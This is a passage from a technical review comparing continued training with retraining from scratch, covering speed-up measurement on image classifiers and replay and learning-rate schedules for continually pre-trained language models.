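If the rule covers only the raw examples, a developer may be able to keep summaries of them. Shen and colleagues' category averages helped a great deal on ImageNet, and Fan and colleagues' sums helped in sound localisation. But summaries can take more space than the data. Each input in the sound experiment is 306 numbers, so 500 recordings of one direction take 153,000 numbers, while the main table of sums for that direction has a million. Whether a summary still counts as personal data depends on the rule and on how many people's records went into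 it, since an average over one patient's scans reveals much more about that patient than an average over thousands of patients' scans.

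## Measuring the saving against a run from scratch

The same continued run can look five times as fast as a run from scratch or less than three times as fast, depending on how well the developer set up the run from scratch and what accuracy both runs have to reach.

### What to hold fixed

Both runs should use the same architecture and finish on the same data. If they also use the same minibatch size, every training step takes the same number of arithmetic operations, so their computation can be compared by counting steps. Verwimp and colleagues count steps for this reason. Step counts understate the computation when a method does extra work outside the ordinary steps. In a two-round test on CIFAR-10 by Shin and colleagues, DASH needed two fewer epochs of training than shrink and perturb, but its extra pass over the data offset about half of that saving.

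The saving in GPU memory can differ from the saving in arithmetic operations. *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) updates a system that picks a suitable model for each request from a growing collection. Its continual updates used 47 per cent fewer operations and 61 per cent fewer gigabyte-hours of GPU memory than retraining from scratch, and 45 per cent fewer operations and 48 per cent fewer gigabyte-hours than cumulative training. By these figures, cumulative training itself used only about 4 per cent fewer operations than a run from scratch, but about a quarter fewer gigabyte-hours. For a deployment 50 times the size of the benchmark, the paper estimates that continual updates would save more than $170,000 a year compared with retraining from scratch.

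The developer should tune each run separately, because the best learning rate, schedule and weight penalty for random weights may not be the best for trained ones. As with dropout, anything that improves the continued run should also go into the run from scratch. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), Oh, Park and colleagues trained networks on half of a dataset and then on all of it. With a weight penalty, most of the small warm-started networks beat a fresh one, but the fresh one had no penalty. In a separate test, one such penalty raised a small fresh network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.0 to 70.4 per cent. When Ash and Adams gave both networks the same penalty, the fresh one stayed ahead.

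Several random seeds are necessary because the differences between updating and retraining are often small. In Shin and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between seeds reached 0.6 points, about the size of the gap that Verwimp and colleagues found between plain continuation and a run from scratch.

Old and new data also need separate test sets. Suppose 70 of 100 equally common categories are old. A network that gets 66 per cent right on both groups averages 66, and so does one that gets 72 per cent on the old categories and 52 on the new. The second result is a realistic risk when the developer keeps a lot of old data. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, added CIFAR-100's categories in ten steps and found that accuracy on each new group generally fell as the store of old images grew. Verwimp and colleagues report only accuracy on the combined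 test set, which could hide lower accuracy on the new data.

Cho and colleagues report that their method uses a quarter to a third of the compute of leading continual-learning methods, but this comparison doesn't measure the saving against a run from scratch.

### The relative speed-up

Verwimp and colleagues define speed as the first training step at which a network's test accuracy reaches a target. If a is the accuracy that the run from scratch ends up with, the relative speed-up is

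L_r = (steps the run from scratch needs to reach a) / (steps the continued run needs to reach r per cent of a)

Suppose the run from scratch reaches its final 70 per cent after 40,000 steps. The continued run reaches 69.3 per cent (99 per cent of 70) after 10,000 steps and 70 per cent after 16,000. Then L₉₉ is 40,000/10,000 = 4 and L₁₀₀ is 40,000/16,000 = 2.5.

L₉₉ overstates the speed-up from continuing, because the run from scratch has to reach the full target accuracy while the continued run only has to reach 99 per cent of it. On CIFAR-100, Verwimp and colleagues' run from scratch had an L₉₉ of 1.33 against itself, since it passed 99 per cent of its final accuracy about three-quarters of the way through. One of their continued runs had an L₉₉ of 1.94. If both runs only have to reach 99 per cent, the continued run is 1.94/1.33, or about 1.5, times as fast. The speed-ups below are all L₁₀₀,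 which avoids this problem.

With any fixed target, a method that falls just short has no measured speed-up. Plain continuation on CIFAR-100 peaked at 65.26 per cent, and the target, 99 per cent of the scratch accuracy of 65.92, also rounds to 65.26. The run missed the target by at most about a hundredth of a point, so it has no L₉₉. A developer should look at the accuracies alongside the speed-ups.

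The measure also has a practical limit. It records when the continued run's test accuracy crosses a threshold that can be found only by training from scratch. A developer who skips the run from scratch has to choose the length of the update in advance.

### The total cost of ten chunks

A speed-up on one update matters more when updates repeat. In the earlier example of ten equal chunks, E is the number of epochs in a full training run, and the unit of compute is one pass over one chunk.

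| Procedure | Cost of the tenth update | Total for all ten chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch each time | 10E | 55E |
| Continue on all data, with a quarter-length schedule | 2.5E | 14.5E |
| Continue on new data only | E | 10E |

The middle row starts with a full run on the first chunk, which costs E because there is nothing to continue from. The other nine rounds cover 2 + 3 + … + 10 = 54 chunks at a quarter of the epochs, which is 13.5E. In general, a speed-up of S gives a total of

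E × (1 + 54/S)

With S = 1 the total is 55E, the same as retraining, and with S = 2.5 it is 22.6E. At S = 6, cumulative training takes as little computation as training on only the new data, and it avoids the forgetting that training on only the new data causes.

Even with a constant speed-up, the total amount of training grows with the square of the number of chunks. With 50 chunks, the three totals are 1,275E, about 320E and 50E. A developer who expects hundreds of updates will eventually have to train on a sample of the old data, however good the warm start is.

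### Four changes on CIFAR-100

Verwimp and colleagues' main experiment trains a ResNet-18 on 70 of CIFAR-100's categories and then continues on all 100, with all the old images available. It uses Adam, random crops and flips, and no ordinary weight penalty. The learning rate falls along a cosine curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, from 0.001 to almost zero over 39,100 steps. Each result is an average of five runs. They tested four changes:

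- **Starting weights.** They applied shrink and perturb once, keeping 0.4 of the old weights and adding noise scaled by 0.001. Stronger shrinking generally gave higher final accuracy but slower learning at the start, and the amount of noise made no visible difference.
- **Penalty.** They used L2-init, which pulls each weight towards its original random value, with a strength of 0.01.
- **Sampling.** They ranked the old images by learning speed, the measure from Hacohen and Tuytelaars's work on forgetting, and made the easiest tenth and the hardest tenth ten times less likely to appear in a minibatch than the rest. The easiest images have little left to teach, and the network never learns many of the hardest, perhaps because their labels are wrong.
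- **Schedule.** They let the learning rate fall to its minimum in a quarter of the usual steps.

The table gives each run's best test accuracy in per cent and its speed-up over a plain run from scratch. A dash means the run never reached the plain run's accuracy of 65.92 per cent.

| Changes | Continued: accuracy | Continued: speed-up | From scratch: accuracy | From scratch: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
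| None | 65.26 | – | 65.92 | 1.00 |
| Shrink and perturb | 66.43 | 1.20 | 65.06 | – |
| L2-init | 68.60 | 1.66 | 67.90 | 1.51 |
| Easy/hard sampling | 66.65 | 1.31 | 66.61 | 1.31 |
| Quarter schedule | 64.15 | – | 63.72 | – |
| Shrink and perturb, sampling | 66.76 | 2.53 | 66.61 | 1.31 |
| Shrink and perturb, L2-init, sampling | 69.47 | 1.84 | 68.31 | 1.52 |
| All four | 68.26 | 5.32 | 63.74 | – |

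The right-hand columns show which changes make use of the old network and which improve training in general. Shrink and perturb helps only the continued run, since a fresh network has no old solution to loosen. L2-init raises the continued run by 3.3 points and the run from scratch by 2.0, so more than half of its benefit does not depend on warm starting. Easy/hard sampling gives both runs the same speed-up. When both runs use the first three changes, the continued run is only about 1.2 times as fast as the run from scratch (1.84/1.52).

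Most of the saving therefore comes from the short schedule. With the other three changes in place, the continued run loses 1.2 points when the schedule is cut to a quarter, while the run from scratch loses 4.6. A network already trained on 70 categories can apparently skip most of the period at a high learning rate that a new network needs. Verwimp and colleagues also saw the loss of the plain continued run level off much earlier and then rise again as it overfitted, which is another reason to lower the rate sooner. Lowering the rate in sudden steps led to the same conclusion, though the cosine curve worked better.

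They report results for the quarter schedule only on its own and combined with all three other changes, so it is unclear which of the three makes it workable. The benefits of the changes also don't simply add up. Shrink and perturb with sampling reached the target faster without L2-init (2.53) than with it (1.84), although L2-init added 2.7 points to the best accuracy. A stronger pull towards the starting weights slows learning, so a developer who only needs to match the old recipe might leave L2-init out.

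Filling half of each minibatch with new images gave almost the same curve as sampling old and new images in proportion to their numbers. Verwimp and colleagues explain this by measuring gradients in the plain continued run. The new images' gradients were considerably larger at the very start, but the difference had vanished after about 100 steps. The imbalance that Ash and Adams measured can therefore explain a poor result here only to a limited extent. It may be short-lived here because of the random crops and flips, which Ash and Adams left out.

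To use easy/hard sampling, the developer has to record which images the network classifies correctly in each epoch while training the old model. Leaving out the two extreme groups entirely worked nearly as well and reduces the storage needed.

### Why 5.3 becomes 4.3

The speed-up of 5.3 comes from comparing a continued run with four improvements to a run from scratch with none of them. Leaving the quarter schedule and shrink-and-perturb out of the run from scratch is fair because they make it worse, but L2-init makes it better. Verwimp and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with L2-init added to the run from scratch, and the speed-up fell to 4.3.

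L2-init raises the accuracy of the run from scratch from 65.92 to 67.90 per cent, so the continued run has to reach an accuracy about two points higher to match it. If both runs from scratch reached their best accuracy at the end of the 39,100-step schedule, the continued run needed about 7,350 steps to match the run without L2-init and about 9,000 to match the run with it.

A developer might instead be satisfied with 65.92 per cent and want to reach it with as little training as possible. The run from scratch with L2-init passed that level 1.51 times sooner than the plain one, so the advantage of continuing shrinks to 5.32/1.51, or 3.5. A run from scratch on a half-length schedule, apparently also with L2-init, reached 67.14 per cent, still above the plain run. Against that run, the advantage is about 2.7 at most.

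| Run from scratch | Accuracy to match (%) | Speed-up of the continued run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.92 | 5.3 |
| With L2-init | 67.90 | 4.3 |
| With L2-init | 65.92 | 3.5 |
| With L2-init and half the schedule | 65.92 | 2.7 at most |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The paper's summary gives a cautious figure, a saving of up to 2.7 times.

### Other splits, datasets and streams

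The size of the new chunk affects how short the schedule can be. The next table gives the speed-up of a continued run with the other three changes when CIFAR-100's categories are divided differently. The baseline is still the run from scratch with L2-init.

| Old and new categories | Full schedule | Half schedule | Quarter schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 1.41 | 2.65 | 4.47 |
| 70 and 30 | 1.45 | 2.56 | 4.34 |
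| 50 and 50 | 1.35 | 2.37 | Target not reached |
| 30 and 70 | 1.31 | 2.30 | Target not reached |

When the new categories make up half of the data or more, a quarter of the schedule is too little. Half the schedule still matches the run from scratch in every row, so it is the safer starting point for someone who can't check. In the ten-chunk example, the second chunk doubles the data, and using a half schedule for that round would raise the total only from 14.5E to 15E.

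Verwimp and colleagues then applied all the changes, with a half schedule, to other image collections. ImageNet-100 and ImageNet-200 are subsets of ImageNet with 100 and 200 categories, and the shop photographs come from the Adaptiope collection. The table gives the best accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset (old + new categories) | From scratch | Plain continuation | All changes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
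| CIFAR-10 (8 + 2) | 83.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 2.9 |
| Shop photographs (100 + 23) | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet-100 (80 + 20) | 62.3 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet-200 (180 + 20) | 55.2 | 53.5 | 58.5 | 2.8 |

The runs from scratch in this table use plain training, so the speed-ups are probably too high. On CIFAR-100, adding L2-init to the baseline lowered the speed-ups by about a fifth. A stronger baseline would probably also shrink the 3 to 4 point lead in accuracy on the two ImageNet subsets.

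To test repeated updates, they started with 50 of CIFAR-100's categories and added the rest in ten updates of five. They compared each update with a new run from scratch on all the categories so far. The continued network matched the fresh one in fewer steps every time, and the speed-up grew over the updates. This fits the effect of chunk size, since five categories are a tenth of the existing data at the first update and about a twentieth at the last. The continued network also accumulates more training than any single fresh one, which may be why it often ends up more accurate.

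The new-domain test added users' own photographs to the shop's product images. Plain continuation was nearly as fast as the full method in this test, so the four changes saved little extra time. However, they raised the final accuracy considerably, above both plain continuation and the run from scratch. The photographs added no new categories, which may be why the old weights were a good starting point without modification.

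### Why L2-init helped here and not in stationary tests

The L2-init penalty was the most useful single change in Verwimp and colleagues' table. In Shin and colleagues' stationary stream, it did not improve a warm-started ResNet-18, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 64 per cent. The two experiments differ in several ways, of which the strength of the penalty is the easiest to check.

Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023) introduced L2-init in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*. They point out that under SGD the penalty amounts to a small shrink and perturb at every step. With strength λ and learning rate η, each step closes a fraction 2ηλ of the distance between a weight and its starting value. Shin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a strength of 0.0001, which makes the fraction 0.0000002, or about ten times that with momentum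 of 0.9. Their ResNet-18 trained for about 32,000 steps over all 50 rounds, so the penalty could undo only about 6 per cent of a weight's movement, which is close to having no penalty.

The same arithmetic fits their result with VGG-16, where L2-init recovered most of the gap. The rate was 0.01 and the last round alone ran for about 194,000 steps, enough to pull an otherwise idle weight almost all the way back to its initial value. But the arithmetic doesn't fit the result with the perceptron, which trained for about 110,000 steps at the same rate. The penalty should have had a clear effect there, but accuracy didn't change.

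Verwimp and colleagues used an L2-init strength of 0.01, a hundred times higher, with Adam. When the loss gradient on a weight is close to zero, the penalty makes up most of the total gradient, and Adam scales it up to nearly a full step. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that has moved 0.05 from its start could return in about 50 steps. Kumar and colleagues found that L2-init was sensitive to its strength and that 0.01 worked best across their problems under Adam. Verwimp and colleagues adopted that value without tuning it and found that a broad range worked.

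But strength and optimiser can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues used AdamW, a close relative of Adam, and L2-init recovered almost nothing for them. Oh and colleagues tuned the strength under Adam for a stationary warm start. L2-init helped most of their small networks but not a VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the best strength was the weakest they tried, 0.00001.

The type of stream may matter too. Kumar and colleagues designed L2-init for shifting streams and tested it on five of them, including random relabelling of the same images and a series of new ImageNet categories. The method is meant to pull weights no longer needed for the current data back toward their initial values, from which they can learn something new. This is plausibly useful when new categories arrive. On a stationary stream, the weights that hold memorised details are still in use, so the gradient of the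 training loss counteracts the pull.

A third possibility is that L2-init was acting as a substitute for an ordinary weight penalty, which Verwimp and colleagues' recipe lacked. The 2.0 points it added to a run from scratch suggest this, although Verwimp and colleagues found an ordinary penalty less effective. No experiment has varied the stream, the strength of L2-init and the rest of the recipe separately. Anyone who tries L2-init should tune its strength on their own data, and tune the run from scratch as carefully.

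### Small models and free past compute

The largest dataset in Verwimp and colleagues' tests has 200 categories, and their standard network is a ResNet-18, which is small by current standards. None of their tests uses a stationary stream, the setting in which Ash and Adams first measured the warm-start gap. Shin and colleagues used a larger dataset, the full ImageNet with 1,000 categories, but they also trained a ResNet-18 and tested only a single update, from half of the images to all of them. In that test, DASH converged faster than a run from scratch and reached higher accuracy.

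The accuracy of the baseline is a bigger concern. Verwimp and colleagues' run from scratch reached 65.9 per cent on CIFAR-100, while Shin and colleagues' fresh ResNet-18 reached 76.0 per cent with SGD, a higher learning rate, a weight penalty and augmentation. Under that recipe, a plain warm start over 50 chunks ended at 74.1 per cent, DASH at 74.8 and shrink and perturb at 73.0. All three were less accurate than the fresh network and took slightly more steps in the last round. The step counts aren't a fair test of speed, because the schedule largely fixed the length of each round and Shin and colleagues had chosen the settings to suit the run from scratch. But the results leave open whether a speed-up measured against a 66 per cent baseline would also appear against a 76 per cent one, where a regularised recipe has already achieved much of the available improvement.

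Verwimp and colleagues don't count the steps used to train the old model. Suppose that training took 39,100 steps, the same as a run from scratch on all the data. Adding the 7,350 steps of the update gives 46,450, so a developer who doesn't need a model until the second chunk arrives would use fewer steps by waiting and training once. A developer who needs both models would use 78,200 steps for two runs from scratch, or 46,450 for one run and an update. Over the two rounds, updating therefore reduces the number of steps by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5.3 when the old model's training is left out. The saving grows with each further update, because the first full run becomes a smaller share of the total.

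## Updating language models

Building a language model starts with pre-training, a long stage in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. New text appears every day, so a finished model soon goes out of date, and its developers must choose between training it further on the new text and training a new model from scratch.

The choice between updating and retraining is harder to study in large models, because the run from scratch needed for comparison is so expensive. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) used 276 machines with six GPUs each to train a model with 9.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Old text is often easy to keep, though. Chen and colleagues rate replay, which mixes old data into the new training data, as competitive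 with other methods for pre-training, despite the storage it needs.

Language models also fit their training data much less closely than image classifiers do. A classifier may train on each picture hundreds of times, while a language model typically trains on each passage about once. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The smaller of Ibrahim and colleagues' two models, with 405 million weights, had a loss of 2.17 on held-out text from an English collection called the Pile after training on 300 billion tokens of it. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 11 per cent for the right token. The warm-start gap for classifiers compares two networks that both fit their training set, so it doesn't carry over exactly. The nearest equivalent is the difference in loss on unseen text between two models trained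 on the same material.

### Eleven years of monthly updates

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated a long series of updates in *TiC-LM* by training a model on 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, one at a time. The snapshots date from May 2013 to July 2024. Earlier experiments on web-scale text had between two and seven rounds of updates.

The model had 3 billion weights and was first trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013. It then went through 113 monthly updates of equal length. In the smaller version of the experiment, each update used about 1 billion tokens, for a total of 220 billion including the initial training. In the larger version, each update used about 2.9 billion, for a total of 440 billion. The updates in the larger version took about 4,500 GPU-hours altogether, or roughly three days on the 64 GPUs used.

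For comparison, Li and colleagues trained seven models from scratch, one about every two years, each on text drawn evenly from all the months available by then. Each was trained on as many tokens as the smaller continued run had seen by the same date. Together the seven used 1.16 trillion tokens, so the larger continued run used 62 per cent less computation.

The table gives each method's loss minus the loss of the last model trained from scratch (July 2024), both measured on the same text, so lower is better. "Older months" averages over text from before each update, and "current month" over text from the month of the update.

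| Method | Total tokens | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on new text only | 220 billion | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| Updates with half old text | 220 billion | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| Updates on new text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Updates with half old text | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half old text, lower peak learning rate each month | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
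| Seven models from scratch | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

The main result is in the fifth row, where the model nearly matches the seven models on older text and beats them on current text. Without replay, the model learned each new month's text well but got steadily worse on text from earlier months.

On older months, the best 220-billion-token runs had a loss about 0.025 higher than the seven models trained from scratch on the same number of tokens each, so their perplexity (e raised to the loss) was about 2.5 per cent higher. The larger run closed that gap but used twice as many tokens as any single model trained from scratch.

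The comparison on current text is also biased toward the continued runs. Li and colleagues evaluated twelve versions of each run, roughly a year apart, against the most recent model trained from scratch. For half of the versions, that model was already between eight months and a year old.

The 62 per cent also depends on how often the developer would otherwise have retrained. Retraining from scratch every month on the same terms would have taken about 18.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the larger continued run used. A developer who needed only the July 2024 model could have trained it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as that run used.

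On 22 standard tests of knowledge and language understanding, the continued runs with 440 billion tokens averaged 48.8 to 50.1, and the July 2024 model trained from scratch averaged 50.6. The standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.3, so the best continued run was probably slightly worse than the model trained from scratch.

### How much old text, and for which subjects

Li and colleagues also varied the share of old text in the 220-billion-token runs, drawing the old text evenly from all earlier months.

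| Share of old text in each update | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| 10% | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| 70% | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| 90% | 0.022 | 0.066 |

Making replayed text 10 per cent of each update removed nearly half of the loss on older months and barely hurt performance on the current one. Raising the share above 50 per cent gave almost no further benefit. Giving every month so far an equal share scales badly, because by the last update less than 1 per cent of the tokens would be new. Li and colleagues suggest making about half of each update new text, or slightly more.

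The right share of older data also varies with the subject, which a single average over the web would hide. On past versions of the documentation for PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks first released in 2016, the 440-billion-token run without replay did 0.020 better than the July 2024 model. The run with an equal share for every month did 0.106 worse, because so many of its tokens came from pages that predate the library. Mathematics changes more slowly. On older answers from a mathematics forum, the run without replay was 0.048 behind, while the run with equal shares was 0.025 ahead, level with the series of models trained from scratch.

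The methods that keep no old text helped less. With 440 billion tokens, elastic weight consolidation lowered the figure for older months from 0.082 to 0.055 but raised the figure for the current month from −0.011 to 0.011. Learning without Forgetting changed neither figure. Both methods needed about 30 per cent more computation in Li and colleagues' implementation.

### How far to raise the learning rate

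The first run, on data from May 2013, used a learning rate that peaked at 0.003 and fell to 0.00003. For the updates, Li and colleagues raised the rate at the start of each month's data and lowered it by the end, trying several peaks. The table gives the results for the 220-billion-token runs without replay.

| Peak rate in each update | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.197 | 0.083 |
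| 0.0003 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| 0.0001 | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| 0.00005 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| 0.00003 | 0.060 | 0.042 |

The best peak learning rate for current text was 0.0001, one-thirtieth of the original. Higher peaks did worse on both current text and retention, while lower ones gave up some performance on current text for better retention. Also lowering the peak from month to month gave results close to those in the bottom row. Li and colleagues chose the peak using only the first ten months, since a developer cannot tune on text that doesn't exist yet.

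Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) took a model with 410 million weights, trained on the Pile, and continued training it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection. Gradually raising the learning rate back to its original peak of 0.0003 and then lowering it gave a better loss on the new text than holding the rate constant. Doubling the peak improved the loss on the new text further but worsened it on the old text. Ibrahim and colleagues confirmed the pattern and advise returning to about the original peak.

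The size of an update explains most of the disagreement. One of TiC-LM's smaller monthly updates lasts about 1,900 steps, while Ibrahim and colleagues' continued run on SlimPajama lasted about 132,000. Raising the learning rate does immediate damage, and the model takes time to recover. Gupta and colleagues isolated that damage by re-warming a model on 50 billion more tokens of the Pile, the text it had already trained on. The loss rose although the data hadn't changed, and the model did not recover within the run. In their main experiment, the model with a constant rate did better on the new text for the first 100 billion tokens, and the re-warmed models overtook it only later. A monthly update of 1 billion tokens ends long before that point, and the damage then repeats 113 times.

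The factor of 30 also exaggerates the difference, because Li and colleagues started from a peak learning rate ten times higher than Gupta and colleagues did. The recommended rates are 0.0001 and 0.0003, respectively, and even these aren't strictly comparable because the models and training code differ. A developer could sensibly start with the original peak for a rare update about as large as the first run, and with something near the final rate for frequent small updates.

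Gupta and colleagues found that the length of the warm-up, the initial rise in the learning rate, hardly mattered. Warm-ups of up to 2 per cent of the tokens gave the same results after 50 billion tokens. Starting at the peak rate caused a brief spike in the loss, with no lasting effect.

### Adding one large collection

Ibrahim and colleagues compared their recipe with training from scratch. They trained models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then continued with either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a mild shift in the data, or 200 billion tokens of German web text, a strong one. They trained the from-scratch models on the Pile and the new data mixed together.

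Replaying old text does not increase the compute for an update in these experiments. If 5 per cent of the update is old text, the model reads 5 per cent less new text. The table gives the final loss on held-out text for the models with 405 million weights.

| Share of old text | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
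| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| From scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Including 1 per cent old text in the training data removed two-thirds of the forgetting after SlimPajama and about half of it after German. The German update needed much more old text to match the Pile loss of the run from scratch. For their final comparisons, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5 per cent for SlimPajama, the mild shift, and 25 per cent for German, the strong one. At 25 per cent, the average of the Pile and German losses was 1.75, the same as for the run from scratch.

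The larger model, with 9.6 billion weights, gave similar results. With 5 per cent replay, its loss was 1.79 on the Pile and 2.00 on SlimPajama, against 1.72 and 2.02 when trained from scratch. The averages differ by 0.02, as they do for the smaller model. Without replay, the larger model forgot slightly less than the smaller one, 0.23 against 0.27.

As with image classifiers, the saving depends on whether the first model's training is counted. The SlimPajama update processed 300 billion tokens, half as many as training from scratch, and the German update processed 200 billion, compared with 500 billion from scratch. If the 300 billion tokens used to train the original model are included, updating and retraining process the same number in both cases.

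Ibrahim and colleagues also trained a model on SlimPajama one domain at a time, with all the code in one block, for example. The results were poor, and the researchers recommend mixing domains within each update wherever possible.

### A schedule with no fixed end

The usual learning-rate schedule has to know in advance how many tokens are coming, because it spreads its decline over all of them. Once it has ended, the next update must start from a very low rate or re-warm and accept the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed what they call an infinite schedule to avoid both problems, and *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) tested it on larger shifts. It has four phases:

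1. The rate rises in a straight line to its peak, η_max.
2. It falls along a cosine curve to a moderate level, η_const.
3. It stays at η_const for as long as there is data.
4. When the developer wants a finished model, the rate falls exponentially to η_min.

In the fourth phase, if s is the share of the phase completed, the rate is

η_const × (η_min / η_const)^s

If η_const is 0.0001 and η_min is 0.00003, the learning rate is about 0.000055 halfway through its final decline. This decline lowers the loss quickly, which is why a deployed model needs it.

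The developer saves a copy of the weights just before the fourth phase, then deploys the finished model. The next update resumes from the saved copy at η_const, so it doesn't need another warmup, and no phase depends on the final number of tokens. However, training done during the decline doesn't carry over to the next update. A developer who starts from someone else's released model usually has only the finished weights and cannot use the method straight away.

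In the language experiment, a model with 570 million weights read 100 billion tokens each of English web text, program code and German. After the switch to code, every version of the infinite schedule forgot less English than the repeated cosine schedule did. A low η_const forgot least but learned code slightly less well. On seven English tests after the code stage, the average accuracies in per cent were:

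| Schedule | No replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cosine | 38.58 | 46.37 |
| Infinite, η_const = 0.0001 | 40.09 | 46.39 |
| Infinite, η_const = 0.0002 | 39.31 | 46.81 |

The infinite schedule added at most 1.5 points, while replaying old data added between 6 and 8. With replay, the schedule's advantage shrank to less than half a point. After the German stage, all three schedules scored within 0.04 points of each other on German tests. The infinite schedule is convenient, but its benefit is modest, and it doesn't remove the need to replay old data.

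Some developers have used parts of this recipe on real models. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-Coder-V2 by continuing from a version of an earlier model saved before its learning rate had declined. It trained on 6 trillion more tokens, 30 per cent of them replayed from the original pre-training data. The resulting model wrote code much better and kept most of its ability with ordinary language. Glorioso and colleagues used 60 per cent replay over 50 billion tokens of high-quality text. These examples show that large updates can improve a model without wrecking it. But the improvements are measured against the starting model, so they are little evidence of how a fresh run on the same mix would have done.

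### Replay or a bigger model

Replaying old text in addition to the new text takes extra computation. If a share α of each minibatch is old, the model processes 1/(1 − α) tokens for every new one, which is 1.33 at 25 per cent and 2 at 50 per cent. The extra computation could instead be used to train a larger model. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two uses for models with between 99 million and about 6 billion weights. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of English, then French, then German. The table gives the final loss, averaged over the three languages.

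| Model size (weights) | No replay | 25% replay | 50% replay | 25% replay with gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 3.23 | 2.86 | 2.65 | 2.80 |
| 560 million | 2.90 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| 1 billion | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.18 |
| 6 billion | 1.47 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

With 25 per cent replay, the 560-million-weight model reached a lower loss than the 1-billion-weight model without replay (2.40 against 2.50), and used less computation per new token. The researchers fitted curves to the results for all the model sizes and concluded that, for the same added computation, the first 25 per cent of replay lowers loss more than enlarging the model does, but going from 25 to 50 per cent lowers it less.

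Gradient alignment goes back to the cause of forgetting, the conflict between gradients from old and new text. It steers training towards weights where gradients from different examples agree. The researchers used a cheap method called Reptile. Every 500 steps it compares the current weights with those of 500 steps earlier and keeps only a tenth of the movement:

weights ← earlier weights + 0.1 × (current weights − earlier weights)

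A 2018 mathematical analysis showed that Reptile approximately lowers the loss and raises the dot products between gradients from successive minibatches. With replay, those minibatches contain old and new text, so learning from one should interfere less with the other. Reptile adds almost no computation, and in a model with 6 billion weights, 25 per cent replay with Reptile gave a lower loss than 50 per cent replay without it.

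These numbers overstate how much replay reduces forgetting, at least for the largest model. After the English stage and before any French, the 6-billion-weight model had an English loss of 1.90 without replay and 1.20 with 25 per cent replay. By the end, the losses were 2.00 and 1.30, so English worsened by 0.10 in both cases. The early gap probably arose partly because the method replays text from the beginning, which gave the model extra passes over the English text. Replay did reduce forgetting in the 1-billion-weight model, whose English loss rose by 0.70 without replay and by 0.28 with it.

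### Is there a warm-start gap at this scale?

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with 50 per cent replay is the cleanest of these tests. The continued model and the one trained from scratch processed the same total number of tokens, and forgetting was no longer a problem. The continued model's loss was 2.16 on the Pile and 2.54 on SlimPajama, compared with 2.17 and 2.53 for the model trained from scratch. If starting from trained weights were harmful in itself, the harm should have shown up here, particularly because the continued model had read 150 billion fewer tokens of SlimPajama.

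With 5 per cent replay, the 9.6-billion-weight model did worse on the old collection than the model trained from scratch, and slightly better on the new one. This pattern fits mild forgetting better than a warm-start gap, which should also hurt performance on the new text.

One result from Li and colleagues may show a disadvantage of updating. They took the model trained on May 2013 and continued training it on all 113 later months at once. It averaged 49.9 on the 22 standard tests, against 50.6 for the model trained from scratch, a difference of a little over two standard deviations. However, the continued model's training data included 110 billion tokens from May 2013 alone, while the other model's data was drawn evenly from all the months. Li and colleagues mention this bias as a possible cause of the difference.

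Gupta and colleagues describe their setup as analogous to the halves experiment of Ash and Adams, and their continued models beat a model trained from scratch. But that model had read only the new collection, while the continued models had read both, so the result shows useful transfer but can't rule out a gap between continued training and retraining on both collections. Their test of earlier starting points is better evidence. If long pre-training had damaged the model's ability to learn, weights saved partway through should have adapted better than the final weights. They adapted worse, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that plasticity had not suffered.

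There is reason to expect a smaller gap in language models than in image classifiers, because the main explanations for the classifiers' gap depend on old examples that the network fits almost perfectly. A model with 405 million weights that has read 300 billion tokens once has seen about 740 tokens per weight, and it can't memorise most of them. When that model was first given text from SlimPajama, its loss was 2.70, only about a quarter above its loss of 2.17 on the Pile, so the old text still produced large errors.

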